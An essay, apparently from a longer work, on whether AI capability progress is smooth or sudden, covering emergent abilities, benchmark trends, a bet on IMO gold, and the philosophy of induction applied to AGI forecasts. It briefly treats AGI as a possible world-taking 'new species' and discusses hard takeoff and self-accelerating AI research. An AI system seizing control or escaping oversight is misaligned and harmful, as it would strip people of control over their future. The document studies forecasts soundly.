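AlphaZero's ten-year lead over the trend was just enough for AI Impacts to count it as a jump. At 200 Elo points a year, that lead is 2,000 points, so AlphaZero would have been a 100,000-to-one favorite against a program that had stayed on trend. Yudkowsky's instinct about Go was therefore better than Christiano's first estimate, though the result still fit Christiano's view that small fields can jump.

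### Abilities that appear at a certain size

In 2022 the argument moved to language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei, Tay and colleagues, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. In one of their examples, successively larger versions of GPT-3 got almost every three-digit addition wrong until the model reached 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply.

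Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten digits and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the rest. The chance that the whole answer is right is

p¹⁰

As p rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, the chance of a perfect answer goes from 0.6% to 3%, 11% and 35%. The model improves by the same amount each time, but its score on a test that gives no credit for nine digits out of ten stays near zero at first and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 questions, the 60% model would more likely than not score zero.

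When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. They also found that over 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. By scoring harshly, they could also make the abilities of ordinary image-recognition networks look emergent.

This was a strong result, but the harsh score is often the one that matters. A bank can't use a transfer with nine correct digits out of ten, and a program with one fatal bug doesn't run. If users care about the whole answer, a model's usefulness rises suddenly even though its underlying skill improves gradually. The result therefore doesn't show that sudden abilities are an illusion, though people sometimes read it that way.

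A smooth measure does not always exist. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predict text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until text prediction passed a certain level, even under scores that give partial credit. The dispute was still open in 2025, when *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho) collected published attempts to predict a model's performance on particular tasks from smaller models. It found predictable improvement in only 39% of cases, and small changes to the experiment could alter the pattern completely.

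Developers can forecast the next model's accuracy at predicting text much better than they can forecast what it will be able to do. A gradualist who relies on the smooth measure has to know how to convert text-prediction accuracy into a particular ability before the larger model exists. That conversion takes one line of algebra for ten-digit sums, but nobody has an equivalent formula for doing science.

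### The break of 2024

Single tests are noisy, so the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many of them, is a better place to look for a change in AI as a whole. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles it, gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.0 in June 2024. That is a rise of about 3.3 points a year. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely known model trained to reason at length before it answers, and it scored 135.9. By AI Impacts' method, it came early by

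(135.9 − 130.0) ÷ 3.3 − 0.25 ≈ 1.5 years

The 3.3 figure depends on the starting point, and GPT-4 is an unusually strong one. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year, so the earlier rate was near 8. At the earlier rate, o1-preview's score came only six months early. Either way the jump was small, and its lasting effect was faster improvement.

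The steeper trend has continued. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch estimates 14 points a year for the whole period since September 2024, so these figures show no second break in 2026.

By early 2025 nobody had convincingly shown that AI sped up engineering, so AI's help with its own research is an unlikely cause of the 2024 break. A new way of training models and heavy spending seem more plausible causes. Such feedback may steepen the line again, but the one clear change of slope on the index isn't evidence for it.

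The index can miss jumps because it averages over many skills, which hides a leap in any one of them. Its points are also a statistical construction that doesn't correspond to anything people use or buy. The index could rise by a steady 15 points a year while what AI can do for a chemist changes very unevenly.

### Ten years in a fast field

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. In METR's January 2026 table, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR then found a modeling problem that had inflated recent values by up to a fifth, and later estimates from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at around four months. Like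 Epoch's index, the time horizon changed slope, and at about the same time.

The test can no longer measure the newest models precisely. In spring 2026, METR could only put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. This chart therefore couldn't show a jump from 20 hours to 2,000.

Even a perfect chart would have trouble showing a jump as AI Impacts defines one. A metric that doubles every four months doubles three times a year and thirty times in ten years. To land ten years ahead of trend, a new model would have to beat the forecast by a factor of

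2³⁰ ≈ 1,070,000,000

If the trend predicted a horizon of one hour, the model would need a horizon of over a billion hours, or more than 120,000 years of continuous work. For battery packs, ten years of progress amounts to less than a sixfold improvement.

A smaller jump would also be alarming. Suppose the trend predicts an AI that can do a day's work by itself, and a company announces one that can do two weeks' work. That is ten times what the trend predicted, but AI Impacts wouldn't record it, because the trend would have reached that level in 13 months, far short of the ten years needed to count. On Epoch's index, a ten-year jump at the present rate would be 150 points, more than three times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

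The absence of ten-year jumps since 2024 is therefore very weak evidence for gradualism, because they would probably also be absent until the last moment if Yudkowsky were right. In a field this fast, it makes more sense to ask how large a surprise was and whether people had time to react to it.

### From 0.5% to 62.7%

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out, produced a larger surprise. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% on 3 September. (Astra also reached 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory, but the foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models.)

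In percentage points, progress sped up from about 7 points a month before July to 24 afterward. But percentages are compressed near zero and near 100, so statisticians often use log-odds instead, the logarithm of the ratio of the success rate to the failure rate. In log-odds, the scores are −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5. They rise by about 1.1 a month up to July and 1.0 a month after it, which is almost a straight line.

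The calculation shows that the same three results can support either smooth progress or a jump, as with the ten-digit sums. It doesn't prove that progress was smooth. Three points are very few, and anyone who picks log-odds after seeing them is doing what Yudkowsky complained about. In March there was no trend on this benchmark to extrapolate.

Over the same six months, the Epoch index rose at its usual rate. A forecaster tracking AI in general would have seen nothing unusual, even though models went from being unable to learn unfamiliar games to being fairly good at it.

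### What forecasters expected of 2025

Forecasts recorded in advance avoid the problem of choosing a curve afterward. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a group that explains AI progress to the public, asked 421 people to predict the best benchmark scores at the end of the year. Epoch AI analyzed the results. The starting scores below account for o3, a model that OpenAI announced just as the survey began.

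| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts for a year in which several scores roughly doubled. On Cybench, where the median was furthest off, some of the forecasters who explained their reasoning had assumed the test was hard instead of extrapolating from earlier scores. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on hacking.

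Flaws in the benchmark may explain the one overestimate. Epoch AI doubted this, because the error rate seemed to be between 5% and 10%. But in February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that hadn't seen the answers in training could hardly have scored above 84%, so 88% was probably out of reach.

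The survey supports gradualism about benchmarks, but the forecasters did well partly because the biggest surprise had come just before they answered, or at least before the organizers updated the figures. The best score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to 24% when o3 was announced, then rose another 17 points over the next twelve months.

The forecasters did much worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but even someone who knew the correct one and expected revenue to triple would have predicted only about $19 billion. AI's capabilities stayed closer to expectations that year than its economic effects did. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 forecast about as well as those who expected it later, so the survey's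 good results that year didn't help decide between their broader views.

### A gold medal by 2025

For the same reason, Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on. They found one disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where the world's best school students try to solve six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. About 8% of contestants win gold.

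In February 2022, Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* set out the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky, following an exchange the previous November. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would win gold under contest conditions in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky never gave a number for that.

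Christiano had competed at the IMO in 2008, and his first reaction was that an AI winning gold by 2025 was out of the question. He raised his estimate after looking up old problems and medal thresholds, and later called his first reaction a classic case of overrating the difficulty of one's own field. He worried that a specialized theorem prover might win gold in a lucky year, when mechanical methods could solve enough of the problems. He thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems that need a new idea.

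In 2024 events seemed to go as he expected. Google DeepMind's specialized systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points out of 42, a silver medal, after experts had translated the problems into formal language and the computers had run for two to three days. Forecasters were still unsure about gold. On 12 July 2025, a few days before the next contest, Manifold's prediction market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, stood at 45%.

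Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, recorded OpenAI's announcement on 19 July that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, working in ordinary language within the time limit and without tools. Its score of 35 points was exactly the gold threshold. OpenAI had three former medalists grade the proofs. Two days later Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported the same score for a Google model, but the contest's own coordinators had graded its answers. Neither model solved the sixth problem.

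Christiano had already published his conditions for conceding, which are on the Manifold page. The AI had to exist before 15 July, solve enough problems completely and keep to the time limit, and its makers could not adjust it after seeing the questions. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. According to a commenter on his original post, he confirmed the outcome and the market resolved to yes.

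*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) calls the result "not super clear cut", since Christiano had mostly doubted that an AI could solve the hardest problem, and none did. That is a fair comment on his beliefs about mathematics, but he had stated a probability for gold, and he lost on that question.

### How much the bet was worth

The result favors Yudkowsky by the ratio of the probabilities that the two men gave it:

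16% ÷ 8% = 2

An observer who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally should now trust Yudkowsky's view twice as much as Christiano's, and one who had favored Christiano at ten to one should still favor him at five to one. Christiano called this one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained a factor of 92 ÷ 84, or about 1.1. Yudkowsky would have to win seven such bets in a row to go from even odds to 100 to 1.

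Even a two-to-one update may be too large. One commenter on Christiano's post thought 1.05 to one was more accurate, because neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano largely agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. The bet compared predictions based on a few hours of thought about olympiad problems, and he warned beforehand that it was weak evidence about extrapolating trends, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. It was also weak evidence about crowded fields, since few people had been working on the problem.

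Yudkowsky's number wasn't distinctive either. Christiano suspected that most people in deep learning would have gone higher than 16%, and an early trader on the market reported betting it down from 58% to 40%. Anyone who said 40% in 2022 would have given what happened five times the probability Christiano did, and two and a half times the probability Yudkowsky did, without having any theory of AGI.

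Christiano said in advance how a loss would change his views. He might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, a little more than doubling the odds, because an AI winning gold would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort than on slow, smooth scaling. He added that he would raise it less if the AI won without being able to solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

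### Was the gold medal a jump?

An IMO gold medal is another all-or-nothing score, and the 2025 problems happened to suit the models. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems that the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Five problems had been that easy only once before since 2000. AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and a Google model had solved one rated 30 from a similar American contest in spring 2025. Epoch AI concludes that the models had mainly become more reliable. If the third problem had been harder, the same models might well have won silver, and Christiano might have won the bet.

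*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* treats the method as the more important news. The 2024 systems were built for formal mathematics, whereas OpenAI said it had used general techniques and trained no special olympiad model. If that description is right, this was a real advance. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the result had surprised many of his colleagues. But a mathematician quoted in the same piece pointed out that contestants have an hour and a half per problem, and that AI was due, by METR's chart, to manage tasks of that length at about that time.

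Forecasters' expectations changed far more abruptly than the technology did. In July 2021 the median predicted date for an AI gold medal was 2043. A year later it was 2029, and by July 2024 it was 2026. Most of that shift had happened three years before an AI won gold.

### Has AI become less jumpy?

Christiano predicted in 2021 that AI would advance more smoothly as the field grew. In the chat by Christiano and colleagues, he said that deep learning was already producing "fewer and fewer big surprises". Since then AI has become one of the largest industries in the world, so his forecast has had a serious test.

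Christiano's view that progress is smoother when more people work on a problem has held up well on the broadest measure. Go programs were about ten years ahead of trend at a time when few people worked on them. The largest departure from trend on Epoch's index was between six months and a year and a half, and it came in 2024, when the field was enormous. Leading companies now also have close rivals, as Christiano would expect. Two companies reached the same score at the same olympiad, and Epoch AI notes that a third, Harmonic, solved the same five problems with formal proofs.

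The comparison somewhat favors his view. The index averages many tests, while Go is a single game, so the index would look steadier even if progress on individual skills had not become steadier. AI also improves much faster now than Go programs did before AlphaGo, so a jump of the same size equals fewer years of progress. On individual benchmarks, such as FrontierMath in late 2024 or ARC-AGI-3 in 2026, there is little sign that surprises have become smaller.

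The change of slope is a bigger problem for his simple rule that future progress in a domain will resemble past progress. A forecaster in June 2024 who started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130.0 and added 8 points a year, about the rate until then, would have predicted a score of 167 in early 2029. GPT-6 Astra reached that score in September 2026, nearly two and a half years earlier, although there had been no large jump in between.

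## When an exception to a trend is justified, and what uneventful years prove

A forecaster who missed the faster progress after 2024 had applied Christiano's rule correctly, but AI's past rate of progress had stopped being a good guide to its future rate. Philosophers call an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones an induction, and have long known that some inductions fail even when every observed case supports them. Their attempts to say which inductions deserve trust can help us decide whether forecasters may treat AGI as an exception.

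### Which class AGI belongs to

In the nineteenth century the logician John Venn asked how likely John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, was to reach sixty-one. Smith belongs to many groups, including fifty-year-old Englishmen and tuberculosis patients, and each has its own death rate. The estimate therefore depends on which group the forecaster chooses, which is called the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, advised forecasters to use the narrowest class for which they have reliable statistics. If two classes overlap and nobody has figures for the overlap, he thought their only option was to collect them.

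Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this difficulty affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide our reasoning and decisions. He thinks part of the difficulty disappears if every probability is relative to some condition. Smith's probability of survival as a fifty-year-old Englishman can then differ from his probability as a patient without the two conflicting. But he concedes that we still don't know which to rely on.

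Forecasters have put AGI in at least three classes, which give very different answers.

| AGI as | Past cases | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A technology | AI Impacts' 38 trends | About a 0.1% chance of a large jump per trend per year |
| A further AI system | Leading models on Epoch's index since 2023 | A lead over the trend of a year and a half at most |
| A new intelligent species | Humans, perhaps with their extinct relatives | A 9% to 67% chance of taking over the world |

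The last row uses Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional formula for estimating a probability from very few cases:

(successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

If humans are the only case, the answer is 2/3. If the class contains the twenty or so known members of the human family, only one of which took over the world, it is 2/22. The answer therefore depends mostly on which species are in the class. Christiano was questioning that choice when he asked why *Homo erectus* wasn't in Yudkowsky's class.

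The classes also cover different events. A large jump on a metric, an early arrival on an index and a takeover of the world can each happen without the others, so averaging the rows would make no sense.

Reichenbach's advice seems to support using AI systems as the reference class, because that class is narrow and has good data. But AGI belongs to a narrower class, AI systems that can do the full range of science, and nobody has observed a member of it. If we waited to observe some, the forecast would come too late to be useful.

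### Base rates and the "outside view"

The usual argument for starting from base rates is that people forecast badly when they think only about the details of their own case. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was helping to write a school curriculum in Israel, and his team expected to finish in about two years. He then asked a colleague how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The colleague had also guessed about two years, even though he knew these figures, because he was thinking about this team and its plans.

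Psychologists call the use of such figures the outside view. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, once urged people to take the outside view far more often than they naturally would. Two years later, in *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) asked them to stop using the term. Someone had told him that forecasters must rely on the outside view because no one has ever seen an AGI takeoff. He thought this was exactly backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to count.

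Kokotajlo had heard people use "outside view" to mean extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and feeling that a claim was too much like science fiction. He put Cotra's model of when transformative AI will arrive on both his list of things people call outside views and his list of inside views. He guessed that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He worried mainly that calling an intuition an outside view made it seem as credible as a statistical method.

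One reviewer of the essay thought this went too far, arguing that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy" and that remembering to take the outside view had often improved forecasts. Another reader kept using the terms because they mark a real difference between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms, but agreed that people had made Hanson's argument from farming and industry to AI sound stronger than it was by calling it an outside view.

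Kokotajlo's advice is useful for the argument about AGI, whatever one thinks of the word. Christiano's rule that progress in a domain will resemble its past is trend extrapolation, and thousands of hindcasts support it for ordinary technologies. Shah's 5% is a reference class forecast with an assumed frequency. Treating AI as a technology or as a new species is one of Kokotajlo's examples of analogy. He holds analogies to a lower standard than reference classes because they can rest on few cases and loose similarity. The success of the hindcasts doesn't support the 5% or either analogy.

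### Green, grue and the unit of progress

A forecaster who has chosen a class still has to decide which of its regularities will continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* illustrates the difficulty with two examples. Observing that one piece of copper conducts electricity gives some reason to think that all copper does, but observing that one man in a room is a third son gives no reason to think that all the men in the room are. The two inferences have the same form, so the form can't be what makes the first one good.

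Goodman, an American philosopher, made the problem harder by inventing the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore support both the prediction that emeralds first examined after that date will be green and the prediction that they will be blue.

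The rule "technologies improve steadily, except that AGI will jump" resembles a claim that something is "grue" (green if examined before a certain date, otherwise blue). Both agree with a simpler rule in every past case and differ from it only in a case nobody has seen. Goodman showed that whether a rule has to mention a particular date or exception depends on the language one starts with, so a ban on such rules would depend on it too. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before that date, otherwise green) would have to mention the date to define "green".

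AI progress presents a real case of this puzzle. By one estimate, algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research effort has also tripled each year. So "efficiency triples every year" and "efficiency rises in proportion to research effort" fit the past equally well. If AI then made research effort grow ninefold each year, the yearly rule would still predict a tripling, while the effort rule would predict that efficiency growth eventually becomes ninefold too. That acceleration would be an exception to the yearly rule, but continued tripling would be an exception to the effort rule, because ideas would have to become harder to find just as research sped up. Yudkowsky objected to Kurzweil on these grounds.

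Goodman's own solution was to prefer "entrenched" words, meaning those that people have often used to make predictions, such as "green" but not "grue". This also counts against a bare exception for AGI. But it doesn't settle whether to measure a trend against years or effort, since forecasters have used both Moore's law and Wright's law for decades. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that entrenchment doesn't solve the riddle, and a long habit of using a word is a weak reason to trust it for something as new as AGI.

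### Bismuth and wax

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, looks for the answer in facts about the subject instead of in words. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so presumably all of them do, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, but it would be rash to conclude that all wax does, because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. Norton concludes that "All induction is local", meaning that no universal rule of induction works and each induction must be justified by some fact about its own domain.

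The category "technology" is much more like wax than like bismuth in this respect, because batteries, bridges and bombs have little in common that would make them improve in the same way. A better reason to extend the trend in battery prices is that a battery has many parts, thousands of engineers improve them a little at a time, and production keeps growing at about the same rate. These facts can also stop being true. The Lucas critique, economists' warning that patterns can shift when policy changes, describes one way this happens.

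Treating AGI as a further AI system would be justified if developers will reach it by the same process that produced the last several models, with people still doing most of the research. Byrnes denies that the process will be the same, and people who expect a strong research loop deny that humans will still do most of the research. Treating AGI as a new intelligent species would be justified if whatever made human abilities appear quickly in evolution also operates when developers train AI. Christiano denies this because evolution wasn't selecting for science. Either way, the dispute over how to classify AGI becomes a dispute about facts, which people can at least investigate.

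Norton regards this as the main practical benefit of his theory. Nobody can say how reliable "some, therefore all" is in general, but chemists can check whether a substance is an element. Before modern chemistry, they didn't know which properties to expect in every sample, or what to conclude from repeated failure. They had failed to turn lead into gold because no chemical method can do it, and to make organic matter from inorganic matter only because they hadn't found the right method. The two failures looked alike until chemists understood the substances. AI forecasters are in a similar position when a model keeps failing at a task or a trend has held for years.

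Critics doubt that facts can settle every dispute about induction. *The Facts of the Matter* argues that the central ones are over the proper standards and aims of inference. Christiano and Bensinger disagreed partly about these in 2021. Christiano judged methods by how well they would score over many forecasts, and hoped to win on whether AI progress was getting less jumpy. Bensinger wanted to know what would happen in one case, and thought that steam engines and telescopes had almost no bearing on it. Even a complete description of the battery industry wouldn't tell them which of these standards to use.

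### Trusting a regularity before its cause is known

Shah argued for gradualism without identifying a fact that justifies extending the trend to AI. He was willing to assume that some unknown cause makes sudden impact rare in other fields and also applies to AI.

Norton's theory partly supports Shah. A fact about elements licenses the inference about bismuth whether or not the scientist knows that fact, just as people can reason validly without having studied logic. But Norton also holds that scientists reduce the risk of an induction by learning more about the fact behind it, which they can't do if they don't know what it is. Shah's argument is an induction that seems rational without any such knowledge, and *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* defends Norton but agrees that inductions of this kind are the natural place to challenge him.

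The history of tides shows both the strength and the weakness of Shah's position. European sailors predicted tides from the Moon long before Newton explained the connection, and in most of their harbors they could rely on two high tides a day. In the 1680s Edmond Halley published a report that Tonkin, in what is now northern Vietnam, had only one. The sailors had been right to trust the pattern at home, but without knowing its cause they couldn't tell where it would fail.

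An illustration with invented numbers supports Bensinger's doubt about the weight of Shah's argument, because so much depends on where the pattern stops. Say the chance of a jump at AGI is 5% if Shah's unknown cause covers AGI, and 50% if it doesn't. Someone who is 80% sure that it does should then put the overall chance at

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%

A forecaster who is only half sure that AGI fits the pattern should say about 28%. Staying near 5% requires being almost certain that it fits, and no list of inventions, however long, can provide that certainty. Doubt alone can't justify 90% either, because with these numbers even a forecaster who was sure that the pattern didn't apply would say only 50%.

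### What 200 uneventful years are worth

Christiano thought that anyone with a general expectation of jumps should be losing credit in every boring year. Invented numbers can illustrate how much. Suppose ten technologies all stay on trend for twenty years, which makes 200 uneventful technology-years. One forecaster had given every technology a 5% chance of jumping each year, and another had given 0.1%, close to AI Impacts' rate for large jumps. The ratio between the probabilities they gave to what happened is

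(0.999 ÷ 0.95)²⁰⁰ ≈ 23,000

An observer who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now favor the 0.1% forecaster by about 23,000 to 1. It takes about 14 uneventful years to double the odds. One jump among the 200 years would cut them to about 440 to 1, and it would take three to put the 5% forecaster ahead. Such a record is probably weaker evidence than these odds imply, because technologies that share materials and customers and went through the same calm decade aren't ten separate tests.

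A forecaster who gives ordinary technologies a 0.1% chance of a jump each year, but gives AGI a 50% chance, makes the same predictions for the 200 technology-years as the 0.1% forecaster and so scores just as well. The same would be true if the AGI probability were 1% or 99%. Yudkowsky held this kind of position in 2021, since he forecast Moore's law as everyone else did. Christiano's complaint is correct about people who expect jumps everywhere, but not about someone who expects one only at AGI.

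Uneventful years can still test a habit of making exceptions. Imagine someone who has named ten milestones in ten different fields, such as the first working version of some long-promised machine, and put the chance of a jump at each one at 50%. If all ten pass without a jump, this person trails a forecaster who said 5% each time by

(0.95 ÷ 0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 600

to 1. Karnofsky's worry about startups is of this kind. A record like that would be a good reason to distrust the person's next exception, even though no battery price ever counted against it. Someone who has only ever made one exception has no such record, good or bad.

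### A jump anywhere and a jump in one place

Smooth progress in AI seems more relevant than smooth progress in batteries, but how much it counts as evidence depends on where the forecaster expected the jump. As another example, suppose a forecaster starts with even odds on two possibilities: AI never jumps, or it jumps once during the next twelve tenfold increases in training compute, with each increase equally likely to bring the jump.

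Suppose the first six increases go smoothly. If there is no jump to come, this was certain to happen. If there is one, it had a 50% chance of happening, because half of the possible places were still ahead. The probability of a jump falls to

(½ × ½) ÷ (½ × ½ + ½) = ⅓

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, work out the same problem for a lost letter. The letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and someone opens them one by one. After seven empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk at all has dropped to 33%. But the chance of finding it in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 33%, since only one drawer is left. In general, if the chance at the start is p and someone has searched i of n equally likely places, then

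chance that it is there at all = p(n − i) ÷ (n − pi)

chance that it is in the next place = p ÷ (n − pi)

The first two columns of figures in this table come from the formulas for AI, with p = 1/2 and n = 12. The last column is for someone who also started at 50% but expects the jump only when AI takes over AI research, which has not happened in any row.

| Smooth increases so far | Jump still to come | Jump at the next increase | Jump still to come, if only at automated research |
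|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.2% | 50% |
| 6 | 33% | 5.6% | 50% |
| 9 | 20% | 6.7% | 50% |
| 11 | 7.7% | 7.7% | 50% |

After six smooth increases, a gradualist can correctly say that a jump is less likely to happen at all, and someone who fears a jump can correctly reply that the next increase is more dangerous than any of the first six. Falk and colleagues give the example of police searching a neighborhood for an escaped prisoner. With each empty house, the police should grow more doubtful that he is in the neighborhood, but also more careful at the next door.

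A forecaster who was certain of a jump would respond to smooth progress as Sherlock Holmes responds to empty busts in a story that Falk and colleagues borrow from Arthur Conan Doyle. Holmes is sure that one of six busts of Napoleon contains a pearl. Because p is 1, empty busts never lower his confidence that the pearl is in one of the six, and each one makes him more confident that it is in the next.

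The last column never changes, because a forecaster who expects a jump only at automated research predicts smooth progress until then. Such a forecast is legitimate and may be true. In 1945 somebody could have correctly forecast that the record for carrying a weapon across the Atlantic would jump when rockets gained enough range. Twelve ordinary years of airplane records would have been no evidence against this. But the forecast's probability came from the formula that links a missile's speed to its range. Uneventful years before the predicted jump can't count against the forecast, so they can't support it either, and the whole 50% has to come from other evidence.

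The forecaster also has to keep the predicted point of the jump fixed. "When AI takes over AI research" could mean almost anything between an AI that writes most of the code and a laboratory with no human staff. A forecaster who redefines the point each time a model reaches it can always say the jump is still to come. One remedy is to spread the predicted jump over stages. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a jump will happen at all, and thinks it is equally likely to come during each tenth of the research that AI takes over. That chance should fall to 41% after three tenths without a jump, and to 9% after nine.

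Putting most of the probability on the final tenth can be reasonable. However fast AI is, the last tasks that only people can do limit the speed of research, and that limit disappears only at the end. Anyone who argues this way should expect the first nine tenths to change the odds little, and should say so before AI gets there.

### Predictions that could count before AGI

An observer can learn something earlier if each side makes predictions about the years before AGI. Only predictions on which the sides disagree help. If one side gives an event a 60% chance and the other gives it 20%, its occurrence shifts the odds toward the first side by a factor of three. Four independent events like it would together shift the odds by a factor of 81.

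Gradualists could state how far ahead of trend a new model could be without contradicting their view. A three-year lead on Epoch's index, at least twice the largest since 2023, should greatly surprise them. Christiano's claim about weak first versions also implies that before any AI can run a whole research project better than people, another that does it badly or at a higher price will have been on sale for a while. It would count heavily against him if the first AI known to do such work were already much better and cheaper than human researchers, and nobody could point to a poorer version from the year before.

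People who expect a hidden core of intelligence have more trouble, especially if they agree with Yudkowsky that nobody can tell beforehand which trend will break. They can still name candidates. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that long-term memory may be a threshold for AI. If so, a model that acquires good long-term memory should improve at many unrelated tasks at once, by much more than its extra training would explain, even on tests that give partial credit. If several companies add such memory and their models stay on trend, that candidate has failed. Byrnes can predict what language models won't do. His example of an AI that builds a billion-dollar company on its own is clear enough, but it is so far off that it would help if he added some easier tasks that he also expects language models to fail.

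The view based on AI research offers the most to measure. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each extra point on Epoch's index had made research about 9% more productive, while a self-sustaining loop would need about 15%. People who expect an acceleration should predict that this figure will rise with new generations of models. Once it passes the threshold, progress should keep speeding up even at a company that adds no staff or chips for a year. Christiano also expects AI to speed up research, so this result would count mainly against people who think AI will stay on its old trend. Testing his view against Yudkowsky's would require both sides to predict how long research will take to go from, say, twice its old speed to ten times.
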